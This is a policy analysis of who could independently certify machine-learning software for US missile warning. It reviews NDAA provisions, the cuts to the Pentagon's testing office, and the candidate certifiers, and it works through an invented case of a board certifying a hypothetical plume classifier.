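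FAS also wants DARPA and the CDAO to join the Nuclear Weapons Council, a group of senior Defense and Energy department officials that endorses military requirements and settles trade-offs in the nuclear arsenal. They could become full members or attend a subcommittee. A subcommittee would be simpler because the council's governing law does not fix its subcommittees, so the council can create or change them itself. AI specialists would then see plans early, when objections are easier to address. For missile warning, the council that oversees NC3 might be a better choice because it already has to assess the warning system's condition every year.

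Under this plan STRATCOM, the operator, would help write and apply the framework for judging systems it would then rely on. The CDAO is separate from the offices that buy warning satellites, but it is responsible for spreading AI through the department. The National Nuclear Security Administration is the only participant from outside the department, and it would mainly give technical advice once the framework existed. No participant could refuse a system that the Secretary of Defense wanted in service.

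The plan still has advantages. STRATCOM knows what a crew does in the first few minutes after a warning, and an outside team would have to learn this from STRATCOM. The department already holds the classified data that realistic tests need. Most of the plan requires no new law, so work could begin within months, whereas a new agency might take years to hire and clear its staff. A later certifier could also hold the department to the written framework.

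The plan would depend heavily on what the department's leaders want from it, and their recent instructions favour speed. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on military AI law, quotes a January 2026 strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official who delayed a warning system over a doubtful test result would be working against that instruction. The department does not appear to have adopted the FAS framework, although Congress has since given the CDAO a similar task for military AI in general.

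### The assessment team in the fiscal 2026 act

Section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary of Defense to set up a team for AI "model assessment and oversight". The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists what the team's framework must contain: performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with the department's ethical principles for AI. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer leads the team, and its other members are technology and purchasing officials from across the department.

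The team could gain some power to refuse software, because it must design a process for reviewing and approving proposed uses of AI. But Congress set no minimum performance threshold and left important terms undefined. Basumallik and colleagues find this understandable, since a threshold in a statute could soon be out of date and would be hard to change, but they think Congress could have said more about what the team should consider.

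The team might never have to assess the plume classifier. The act requires assessments only of "major" systems, defined as those with at least 500 users in the department each year. A warning squadron's crews might number fewer than 500, but the classifier might reach the threshold if everyone who receives an alert at a command post counts as a user. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems, with highly consequential uses, may have few users, and a missile warning classifier could be one of them. The definition also excludes systems still in development or testing, so a required assessment might come only after the classifier had entered service. The team must separately write guidelines for models the department is considering, and those might apply earlier.

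The act gave the department until 1 June 2026 to form the team, but it is unclear from public documents whether it did. The framework is not due until June 2027, so a warning programme has none to comply with in December 2026. The department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. The team closes at the end of 2030, which leaves it only about three and a half years to apply the framework, even if the framework is finished on time.

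Other parts of the same act seem to apply more directly to warning software. Section 1512 requires a security policy for all the department's AI and machine-learning systems, covering dangers such as poisoned training data and unauthorised access. Section 1507 bars the secretary from eliminating certain teams that attack the department's systems during operational tests, unless the secretary first gives Congress a certification. Neither section addresses whether a classifier can tell a missile from a fire.

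Section 1535 creates a committee of senior officials to prepare policy for much more advanced AI. The committee has no staff or budget of its own, and its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June 2026 that the committee existed, though the law doesn't require the department to announce it.

### The Senate committee's text for fiscal 2027

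The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed much stricter rules for AI in weapons in section 1647 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), its version of the next defence authorization act. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the language to a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted.

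The under secretary for research and engineering would have to verify that a covered system met a list of conditions before the department began developing it, and again before the department put it into use. One condition is a plan for realistic tests that account for what an enemy might do. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose budget the Pentagon has proposed cutting by two-thirds, would have to ensure that the system worked "against adaptive adversaries". The director would also check that later changes had not weakened the system's safety features.

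The Senate text's review would be a form of certification, because a system that failed it could not enter service, but the Pentagon would still be certifying its own systems. The Arms Control Association describes the text as writing the Pentagon's existing review of autonomous weapons into law. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the current directive normally requires three senior officials to approve a weapon at each stage. The Senate text would instead leave the decision to one official, whose main job is to develop new technology and who would first consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The secretary could also give the decision to someone else.

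A verification would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". If that rule applied to the plume classifier, its developers could argue that a retrained version was similar enough to need no new review, even if it behaved quite differently.

Section 1647 would also create a central repository of incidents, modelled on aviation safety reporting. Units would report failures, near misses and unexpected behaviour, including cases in which a system chose the wrong target and nobody acted on it. Such a repository could help missile warning, since NORAD kept no record of its equipment's false reports before June 1980. But if a warning system discards a plume and nobody notices, units can't report it.

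The section would bar the department from using AI for the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, unless another law allowed it. A bipartisan group in Congress sought a similar ban in 2023. The existing law from fiscal 2025 only states a policy, so a prohibition would be firmer. But the section would still let the department use AI in every step that leads up to the decision, including the warning.

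Section 1647 does not appear to cover missile warning. It applies only to lethal autonomous weapons and to AI "used in lethal targeting engagements", and it exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The plume classifier neither fires weapons nor selects targets. A lawyer might argue that it helps to find targets for missile interceptors, since some sensors serve both warning and missile defence. But the section also exempts supervised weapons that intercept fast-moving attacks, which would weaken that argument.

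Congress could close this gap with a short amendment adding missile warning to the list of covered systems. The classifier would then need realistic tests, a record of its incidents and a formal verdict before use, though that verdict would still come from inside the department.

Other sections of the U.S. Senate bill do seem to cover missile warning, because they aren't limited to weapons. The most useful, section 1652, would stop the department from signing or renewing a contract for anything that uses AI until the contractor had given the CDAO an inventory of the system. The inventory would have to list each model's version, the origin and processing of its training data, its measured accuracy, and who had changed it and why. The contractor would also have to be able to deliver an updated inventory within 48 hours of a request.

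A certifier of the plume classifier would want nearly all of this information. Testers would use the training records to decide which infrared recordings to leave out of the test, and a log of changes to detect any undisclosed retraining. The CDAO could hold up a contract if the inventory was missing, but section 1652 doesn't set a minimum accuracy for a system.

Two further sections would make the department examine AI after it enters service. Section 1645 would require it to brief Congress every year until 2030 on matters including its ability to monitor working AI systems in real time for malfunctions and enemy manipulation. Section 1649 would require a study of whether military personnel lose important skills when they rely on AI. The study could compare people's performance with and without AI, and measure how quickly they recover their skills after using AI for a long time. It would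 not have to include missile warning crews, but they would be good candidates because the usual argument for using AI in missile warning assumes that officers can still judge the data themselves.

The bill doesn't consistently favour outside scrutiny. Another section would repeal a requirement for the Government Accountability Office to review missile defence programmes.

### Senator Gillibrand's bill and the fate of the 2027 act

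Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, introduced a separate bill on 2 June 2026 that would ban the use of AI for targeting nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. The committee did not include the ban in its text. Gillibrand's ban would apply earlier in the process than a ban on AI launch decisions, because targeting comes before the order to launch. It still seems to cover the targeting of American weapons, not the detection of foreign ones, so the plume classifier would probably be legal under it.

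Congress does not appear to have finished the fiscal 2027 defence authorization act by early December 2026. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke 2026) was still comparing that version with the Senate committee's in mid-October. The Senate Appropriations Committee's November spending summary, *Defense, 2027*, cites the authorization act by its Senate bill number. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists steps in the House but no compromise text.

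Congress could therefore still change or drop the AI provisions. If the two chambers don't agree before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, both versions of the bill will lapse and the next Congress will have to start again. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for strong limits on military AI in the final act.

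### The missing outside certifier

The table sets out who would do the reviewing under each proposal or law, and what they could do about a bad result.

| Proposal or law | Who would review | Power over software | Covers missile warning? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe review, fiscal 2022 act | Independent reviewers arranged by the Secretary of Defense | Advice | Yes | Commissioned by 2022; no findings published |
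| AI-informed fail-safe reviews | Independent reviewers in each nuclear-armed state | Advice | Presumably | Proposal |
| Shanahan's studies | Military and intelligence leaders, with outside experts | Advice; leaders could then ban some uses | Yes | Proposal |
| FAS risk framework | CDAO and STRATCOM | Whatever the department grants | Yes | Proposal |
| Section 1533, fiscal 2026 act | Team led by the CDAO | Assessment; perhaps approval of uses | Uncertain | Law; framework due June 2027 |
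| Section 1647, Senate text for fiscal 2027 | Under secretary for research and engineering; DOT&E | Approval before use | Apparently not | Not enacted |
| Section 1652, Senate text for fiscal 2027 | CDAO | Can hold up a contract if documents are missing | Apparently | Not enacted |
| Gillibrand's bill | – | Ban on AI in nuclear targeting | Apparently not | Introduced June 2026 |

Only the fail-safe reviews would put people from outside the government in charge of the examination, and those people could not reject anything. The officials who might reject software under the other measures all work for the Defense Department.

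One reason no independent certifier exists may be that the political debate has concentrated on who decides to launch. A ban on AI launch decisions is easy to explain and would require little change from the Pentagon, whose declared policy is already to keep a human in charge. An outside certifier would need money, staff with security clearances and a new law, and it would sometimes stop projects that the Pentagon wanted.

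A better reason is that the public record doesn't show a machine-learning component in use for strategic warning. The analysts who worry most about false information, such as Shanahan, therefore ask for studies first, and creating an agency before anyone knew what it had to certify would be odd. But a new agency would take years to staff, and the Pentagon is already asking companies for AI that identifies missile threats. If Congress waits until such a component is ready for strategic warning, the department will probably have approved it before an outside certifier could begin work.

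## Choosing a certifier and setting up its work

Congress could ask an existing organisation to certify missile warning software, or it could create a new one. A credible certifier would have to pass five tests:

1. It is independent of the developer in judgement, management and money, and legally independent of the Defense Department.
2. It has a legal right to see the classified requirements, the raw sensor data and the detections that the software discards.
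3. It employs people who can test machine learning and people who understand infrared sensors, foreign missiles and the work of a warning crew.
4. It can keep software out of service.
5. It answers to someone outside the department, such as a congressional committee, who can find out whether it has been lax, slow or wrong.

The certifier needs independence to protect it from people who want the software approved. It also needs to be accountable, because a certifier that nobody examined could become as comfortable with the contractors as any programme office.

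No existing organisation passes all five tests. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is an obvious candidate because it already checks weapons, but its recent history shows the risks of placing a checker inside the department.

### The Pentagon's testing office

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons, including rifles that jammed in Vietnam. Under 10 U.S.C. 139, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the president appoints the director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent and without regard to party. The law makes the director independent of the under secretary who buys weapons, and the director can take concerns to the secretary without anyone's approval. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §139*, the services must give the director their test records and admit observers to tests,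 and the director reports to Congress every January.

The law doesn't let the director refuse a weapon. A major programme may not go beyond limited early production until operational testing is complete (Counsel Stack, *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*), but the weapon doesn't have to do well in the tests. The department can also decide to use a system before the director has reported on it, in which case the director sends the report afterwards, under the version of the law in OpenJurist's *10 USC 2399*. A limit on production would do little to restrict the hypothetical plume classifier, because software costs almost nothing to copy.

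In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's test office, calling some of its work redundant. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reported that former officials thought the cuts might get weapons fielded faster but would remove critical oversight. Capaccio's *US lawmakers boost key Pentagon test office slashed by Hegseth* reports that Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year. The department's whole budget for operational test and evaluation was $349 million in fiscal 2025.

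The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren gives the starting number as 126. In the section for space and strategic warfare, where the plume classifier would presumably belong, posts fell from 14 to 3, then rose to 9. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025.

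Warren's letter quotes GAO's findings on the effects. Some of the remaining staff took on programmes in fields they didn't know. For about two months they also lacked access to test data held by the Institute for Defense Analyses. The institute is a nonprofit research centre whose staff had supported the office until Hegseth's order ended the arrangement.

A classified, fast-moving programme might escape the office's oversight altogether. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one fast-track purchasing route were on the oversight list in February 2026. GAO raised the possibility that the services were using such routes to avoid testing. It also asked whether DOT&E needs an explicit legal duty to oversee classified programmes.

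In June 2025 House appropriators asked Hegseth to explain the cuts (Bertuca, 2025, *House appropriators question cuts to independent weapons testers*). For fiscal 2026 Congress provided $336 million, about $18 million more than the White House had requested, and asked for a detailed report within two months. In that year's defence authorisation act, Congress also told the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties.

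The Department of War then asked for $112 million for fiscal 2027, a cut of two-thirds, according to its *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). Warren's letter says that as of May 2026 the department had given Congress no justification for the reorganisation.

This time the House appropriators offered less help. Their June draft (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) provided $127 million, which would restore about 7 percent of the proposed cut. The full committee approved the defence spending bill later that month, 34 to 27, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026). The House's defence authorisation bill, as published by Bill Sponsor, would require the office to have enough deputy directors and to draw them from the government's senior executives. The reorganisation had removed executives of that rank, who had dealt with the services'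 leaders on more equal terms.

The Senate Appropriations Committee released its own spending bill on 16 November. Congress does not appear to have settled the office's budget by early December 2026. A stopgap law was due to expire on 11 December (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*, 2026).

Some of DOT&E's work may well have been redundant, since the services run operational tests themselves and the office mainly supervises them. But the secretary removed most of the staff who exercised the director's legal powers, while leaving those powers unchanged. Congress restored the money for a year but not the staff. If Congress gave DOT&E a veto over warning software, a secretary who disliked its decisions could cut its staff again.

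### The other candidates

The NSA employs experts in cryptography and computer security who hold clearances, and it already certifies the cryptographic products, mostly built by outside contractors, that protect classified information. It would be a good judge of whether someone had tampered with the plume classifier. But telling a plume from a fire requires different expertise. The NSA is also part of the Defense Department.

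The three nuclear weapons laboratories are outside the Defense Department and have secure computers and specialists in sensors and AI. But all three do some work for the Pentagon, and Sandia and Los Alamos build satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions and contribute to attack assessment. The laboratories could run tests well if they kept people who had worked on warning systems off the test team. Because contractors run the laboratories, public officials should make the final decision on certification.

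Federally funded research centres, which are nonprofit organisations with long-term government contracts, have a similar and probably worse problem. The Aerospace Corporation advises the Space Force on its satellites, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory develops sensors and radars, and MITRE began in 1958 as the systems engineer for a computerised air defence network. They know missile warning partly because they helped design it. Before hiring one, a certifier would need to know which of its staff had written requirements, supplied training data or advised the programme office. The Institute for Defense Analyses may be a better choice because its role at DOT&E was to analyse tests, but it too depends heavily on Pentagon money.

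The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates commercial AI models, largely under voluntary agreements with their developers. It is independent of the Pentagon and could help design tests, but it has no evident experience with missile warning and can't forbid anyone to use a model.

GAO is the most independent of the existing candidates because it belongs to Congress, and it has examined missile warning before. But Congress probably can't make it the certifier. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that the head of GAO could not exercise executive power, because Congress can remove that official. Deciding which software the armed forces may use is surely an executive power. GAO could instead audit the certifier.

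Congress could design a new board to pass all five tests, but the board would start with no staff and no experience.

| Candidate | Independent of the Defense Department? | Access to secrets | Skill in AI and warning | Can it refuse warning software? | Accountable outside the department? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOT&E | No, but separate from the buyers | Yes, by law | Some; depleted since 2025 | No | Partly; it reports to Congress |
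| NSA | No | Clearances; would need warning data | Strong on security, less so on infrared sensing | No | Partly |
| Nuclear weapons laboratories | Yes, though they do some work for it | Clearances; would need warning data | Strong | No | Yes, to the Department of Energy |
| MITRE, Aerospace, Lincoln Laboratory | No, because it sponsors them | Often | Strong, partly from work on such systems | No | Little |
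| Commerce Department's AI centre | Yes | Limited | Strong on AI, little on warning | No | Yes |
| GAO | Yes | Wide audit rights | Some; it could hire experts | No, and probably can't be given the power | Yes, to Congress |
| New statutory board | Yes, if the law says so | As the law provides | None at first | Yes, if the law says so | Yes, to Congress and the president |

The best arrangement would probably have the board make the decisions, laboratories or research centres without a stake in the system run the tests, and GAO audit the board. The board might need a few dozen specialists of its own to choose the tests and understand the results. That is a large number for one kind of software, since such specialists are scarce and DOT&E has 45 civilian posts for all the programmes it oversees.

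Until the board was ready, DOT&E could review warning software and send its reports to Congress. Meanwhile, the board could practise, without binding powers, on ordinary updates to the ground software and find out whether the department would give it the records it asked for.

### Certifying the plume classifier

The following case is invented, including its numbers and deadlines. Suppose Congress has created a five-member board that can block warning software, and the Space Force applies to use the plume classifier in its satellite ground software.

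The board first sets the scope of the certificate. It includes the alarm threshold, the code that prepares the images, the crew's display and the archive of discarded detections, because a fault in any of these could hide a launch. The board limits the certificate to strategic warning because warning of shorter-range missiles needs a separate decision.

The biggest danger at this stage is that the programme office treats the classifier as a routine update, so the board never receives an application. The FAA had a similar problem when Boeing described MCAS incompletely. The board needs the military's full list of proposed software changes so that it can choose which to examine. Otherwise the programme office decides what the board sees, and the board may first learn of a change from an incident report.

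Before anyone runs the final tests, the board and the developer agree in writing on what evidence will count. Elected leaders, or officials who answer to them, have already set the highest acceptable false alarm and missed-detection rates. The agreement sets a single alarm threshold, defines a failure and specifies how much evidence each limit requires. It also specifies how far the radars and the crew must make up the shortfall where a test can't produce enough evidence.

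Capture is a risk because the board's staff will spend months with the developer's engineers, and some may hope to work for the company later. Even without doing anything improper, they may come to see the programme's deadline as their own. To detect capture, outsiders could look for limits that are loosened after the results arrive, exceptions that always favour the programme, and staff who leave to join its contractors. The board gives the congressional defence committees a dated copy of the agreement so that any later loosening of the limits is visible. It also adopts the Air Force's three-year restriction on developers hiring the people who checked their software.

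A laboratory team that had no part in building the classifier then tests it on sealed recordings, simulated salvos and scenes chosen to fool it. A board short of staff might delegate too much by letting the developer choose the recordings or operate the simulator. To track this, the board records who chose the data and who ran the test for every finding. If the developer's name appears more often each year, the board is shifting from independent testing to checking the developer's paperwork.

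The board can check the sealed test against later launches. Suppose the classifier misses 1 in 1,000 launches in the sealed data but 4 of the next 200 real ones. The developer may have seen the sealed data, or the data may not have resembled real launches. In either case, the board can't rely on the test.

Testing is expensive, so a loss of funding would probably affect it first. The board would postpone tests, drop systems from its list and rely more on the developer's documents, but it might still issue certificates at the normal rate. Congress could make a funding cut harder to hide by requiring the board to send its own budget estimate directly to the appropriations committees. Congress could also fund the board for several years at a time.

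In this example, the classifier stays within both limits over most of the world, but it discards too many plumes near the edge of the Earth's disc, where the satellites see them at a shallow angle. The board therefore issues a certificate with conditions. Near the edge of the disc, the classifier may label detections but not discard them. Radar data must reach the crew by a route that the classifier can't block. The certificate expires after two years, or sooner if a new type of satellite starts supplying data.

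Vacant seats could prevent the board from reaching a verdict, as they could at the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The warning sign is a member's term nearing its end before the president has nominated anyone. The law could let members stay until their successors arrive. It should also keep existing certificates valid when the board lacks a quorum, but bar the staff from issuing new ones. Otherwise the department will argue that a board without a quorum has no right to hold up its software.

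The department might also accept the certificate and ignore its conditions, so each condition has a deadline and a consequence. For instance, if the Space Force hasn't built the separate route for radar data within six months, the classifier may no longer discard anything anywhere. A growing list of overdue conditions would show that the department was treating them as advice.

### After the certificate

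The developer now wants to retrain the classifier every three months. If a full review takes nine months and the board examines each version in turn, each version will wait six months longer than the one before it. The department would soon be tempted to install new versions without the board's approval.

The board therefore agrees in advance on a faster route for planned retraining. The developer may add new recordings of known kinds of missile, but it may not change the design or the threshold. The board runs the new version beside the old one, repeats the sealed tests with some fresh data and decides within ten days. Any other change gets a full review. The Food and Drug Administration can similarly approve some future changes to AI medical devices in advance.

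Small updates can add up to a large change. If each update changes the classifier's answer on 1 percent of detections, ten updates could change nearly 10 percent, even though each version closely resembles the one before it. The board therefore also compares each new version with the one that last had a full review.

A certificate becomes outdated once the watch floor runs software the board hasn't approved. The board can detect this by computing a digital fingerprint of the running program every week and comparing it with the approved version's fingerprint. A mismatch would reveal an unapproved update, but it wouldn't show whether the new version was better or worse.

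The squadron must report every false plume to the board within a day. Each month, the board's staff compare the archive with radar tracks and later intelligence to look for discarded launches. They also insert practice attacks into a separate copy of the system to see whether the crew or the classifier notices. They never do this in the live system, because it could cause a false alarm like NORAD's in November 1979.

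An absence of error reports may be a bad sign. If the expected rate, based on the tests, is about six reportable errors a year, and the errors occur independently, the chance of a year with none is e<sup>−6</sup>, or about 1 in 400. A year without reports would therefore more likely mean that the crew had stopped reporting errors, or that the archive was losing data, than that the classifier had stopped making them. The board should visit the squadron before concluding that the classifier has improved.

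The certificate also states when the board will withdraw it, for example after two missed launches of a kind on which the classifier passed its tests. A partial withdrawal may be enough. The classifier could keep labelling detections while officers go back to seeing all of them.

Withdrawing a certificate is practical only if the crew has another way to work. If the Space Force has dismantled the old software, or the crew has forgotten how to work without the classifier, the board may leave a bad certificate in force because withdrawing it looks worse. The squadron should therefore work a full shift without the classifier several times a year, since after a year without such a shift the board can no longer realistically withdraw the certificate.

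### A refusal while the old system is failing

Suppose instead that the board wants to refuse the classifier, but the old software is out of action 2 percent of the time, or about a week a year. The new software never stops, but its classifier discards 20 percent of launches of one type of missile. That type accounts for 5 percent of expected launches, so the new software would miss 1 percent of launches overall, compared with 2 percent for the old.

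On average the new software is better. But an enemy who learned of the weakness could fire only that type of missile, and the classifier would then discard 20 percent of the launches. The enemy would probably find it harder to predict when the old software would fail. The refusal is therefore defensible, although it leaves the country without working satellite warning software for a week a year.

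The board could first let the Space Force install the new software with the filter switched off. Officers would see every detection with the classifier's label beside it, and the squadron would need more people to handle the extra work. This would avoid both the breakdowns and the discarded launches, but tired officers might start to ignore anything labeled harmless, so the board would have to test for that too.

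If the crew couldn't cope with the extra detections, the president could sign a waiver overruling the board's refusal for 90 days. The Secretary of Defense could request the waiver but not sign it. The waiver would specify the weakness, and the congressional defence committees would receive both it and the board's refusal, in secret if necessary. In an emergency that left no time for a waiver, the squadron's commander could install a repair at once, and the board would review it within three days.

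Waivers could easily become routine. A 90-day waiver renewed three times would keep software the board had refused to certify in service for nearly a year, and by then the department might regard the board's verdict as one opinion among several. The board should report to Congress how many days the watch floor has run software without a certificate.

The board can also be wrong to refuse certification, and it may be too cautious if people blame it only for failures in software it approved. Each refusal should therefore include the board's estimate of how often the old system will fail while the developer corrects the new one. If the old system fails more often than the board predicted, Congress can ask the members why they preferred it.
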